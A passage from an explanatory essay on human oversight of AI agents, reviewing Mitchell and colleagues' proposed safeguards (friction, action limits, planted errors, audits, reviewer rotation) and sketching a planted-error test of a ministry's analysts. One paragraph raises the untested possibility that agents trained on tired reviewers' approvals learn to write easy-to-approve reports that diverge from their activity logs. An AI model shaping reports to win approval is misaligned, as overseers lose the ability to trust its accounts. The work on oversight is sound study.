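It is too early to know whether the STOC rules improve understanding or catch errors. They have not kept the number of submissions down. The public list showed 1,665 in November 2026, about double the number in recent years. Watching every video once would take about 280 hours if each lasted ten minutes. An author could also read an AI-written script aloud.

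Live questions are harder to prepare for. Mitchell and colleagues suggest prompts such as "what evidence would change your mind?" for people about to approve an AI agent's action, and a manager could ask an analyst the same question. Spending five minutes on such questions before the team shares an important number would be much quicker than a second full check, but it would mainly catch errors in reasoning, not typos.

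### Mitchell and colleagues' proposals for AI agents

Several of these measures appear in a longer list that Mitchell and colleagues compiled for people who oversee AI agents. They think that no single measure is enough, and group them into six categories:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Friction at important moments | Recording a view first, choosing whether to see the AI's answer, confirming before a risky step |
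| Design of decisions | Limits on what an agent may do alone, reviewing related changes together, automatic checks beforehand |
| Monitoring of oversight | Planted errors, audits of past decisions, tracking how quickly reviewers approve work |
| Training | Regular work without AI, evaluating AI output, noticing one's own lapses of attention |
| Workload | Breaks, rotation, sharing long tasks among several people |
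| Design of the role | Choosing qualified overseers, separating them from those who benefit from approval, rewarding careful review |

Mitchell and colleagues did not test any of the measures in their position paper. Researchers have run experiments on some kinds of friction, and studies of pilots and medical training give some support to regular practice. Earlier work on clinical alerts examined how often doctors accept a computer's advice as their workload grows. That research shows that an employer could track changes in how often staff accept such advice, but it does not show that tracking them would improve checking.

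Two of the monitoring proposals are new. One is to track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. The other is to examine whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as reviewers tire. Both are untested and would be hard to interpret. For example, a reviewer might ask fewer questions because she has stopped paying attention or because the agent now answers them in advance.

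The second idea is to run audits that compare an AI agent's account of its work with the log of what it did. These audits would help detect a problem that training could cause. If developers treat a person's approval as a sign of good work, approvals from tired reviewers may teach an agent to write reports that are easy to approve. Mitchell and colleagues raise this as a possibility but haven't observed it.

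Limits on what an agent may do alone could reduce approval fatigue. An agent that asks permission 60 times a day, for example, might need to ask only before the three steps that are hard to undo. Shi and DiFranzo likewise recommend checkpoints before consequential changes, since approval comes too late once a message has gone out. Of the 63 public papers and documents about AI agents they examined, 37 had clear records of the agent's activity, but only 6 had clear information about where a person could intervene. The sample wasn't representative, and developers may have controls they don't describe publicly, so a buyer may still have to ask about them.

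Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise while it works. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. The Norwegian colonoscopy study gives some reason to think experienced staff can keep their skills.

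Another objection is that better explanations and logs will be enough. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these help, but point out that a tired reviewer may not read them and that an explanation can be wrong. The last objection is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They respond that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now, and that training based on people's approval depends on those people judging well. Their answer is convincing for now, but it doesn't settle how much human checking will be worthwhile once AI models are much more reliable.

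### A plan for measuring checking ability

An organisation can't tell which of these measures it needs without knowing how well its people check work now. Suppose the ministry has 20 analysts. Each quarter, every analyst could check ten short files without AI, five with one planted error each and five with none. The results would show how many of the 100 planted errors the team caught and how many of the 100 error-free files it wrongly flagged. At half an hour per file, the test would take each analyst five hours, or about 1% of the quarter.

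The clean files are essential, because an analyst who flagged everything would find every planted error. Suppose the team finds 70% of errors and flags 10% of clean files in the first quarter, then finds 80% of errors but flags 30% of clean files a year later. It catches more errors because it flags files more readily, but its ability to tell faulty files from clean ones has fallen from 1.81 to 1.37 on the d′ scale from Gan and Gan's model.

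Results from one quarter would be too imprecise for most decisions. If the team finds 70 errors out of 100, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 60% to 79%. Four quarters would test the team on 400 errors, which is about enough to detect a fall of ten percentage points from one year to the next. The files should be new each time but similar in difficulty, because an easier set could hide a decline.

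The ministry could add a smaller test in which analysts see the model's assessment of each file, to tell whether they miss errors because they defer to the model or because they lack skill. It would be sensible to have analysts who defer form their own judgement before seeing the model's, and to give practice to those who lack skill. Running the same files through the model alone would show which errors it misses, including new kinds nobody had noticed.

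The ministry can also use training records to find out how long a new analyst takes to reach the required standard. It needs this figure to decide how much skill to keep in reserve.

An organization should measure each checking role separately, because a combined headcount can hide a shortage in one role. Gan and Gan report that submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, rose by 60% between 2024 and 2025, while its list of reviewers more than doubled. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help make decisions, grew by only 32%, so their average load rose from 11.6 submissions to 14.1.

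The last part of the plan is to track how often staff still ask each other about their work. Once a quarter, they could list the colleagues they asked in the past week and those who asked them. They could also say whether anyone had pointed out a problem they hadn't asked about. Comparing both sides' answers would reveal some of the exchanges that one side forgot. The ministry should record the number of questions as well as the share that goes to AI.

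A fall in questions alone would not be a problem, but it would be more worrying if unrequested corrections also fell, or if juniors had stopped asking the people who know the most. The survey would take a few minutes, but it would reveal who seeks help, so managers should see only group totals. They should also see only group totals for the detection tests, because an analyst who fears that a poor score will affect her pay has a reason to use AI on a test meant to measure how well she does without it.
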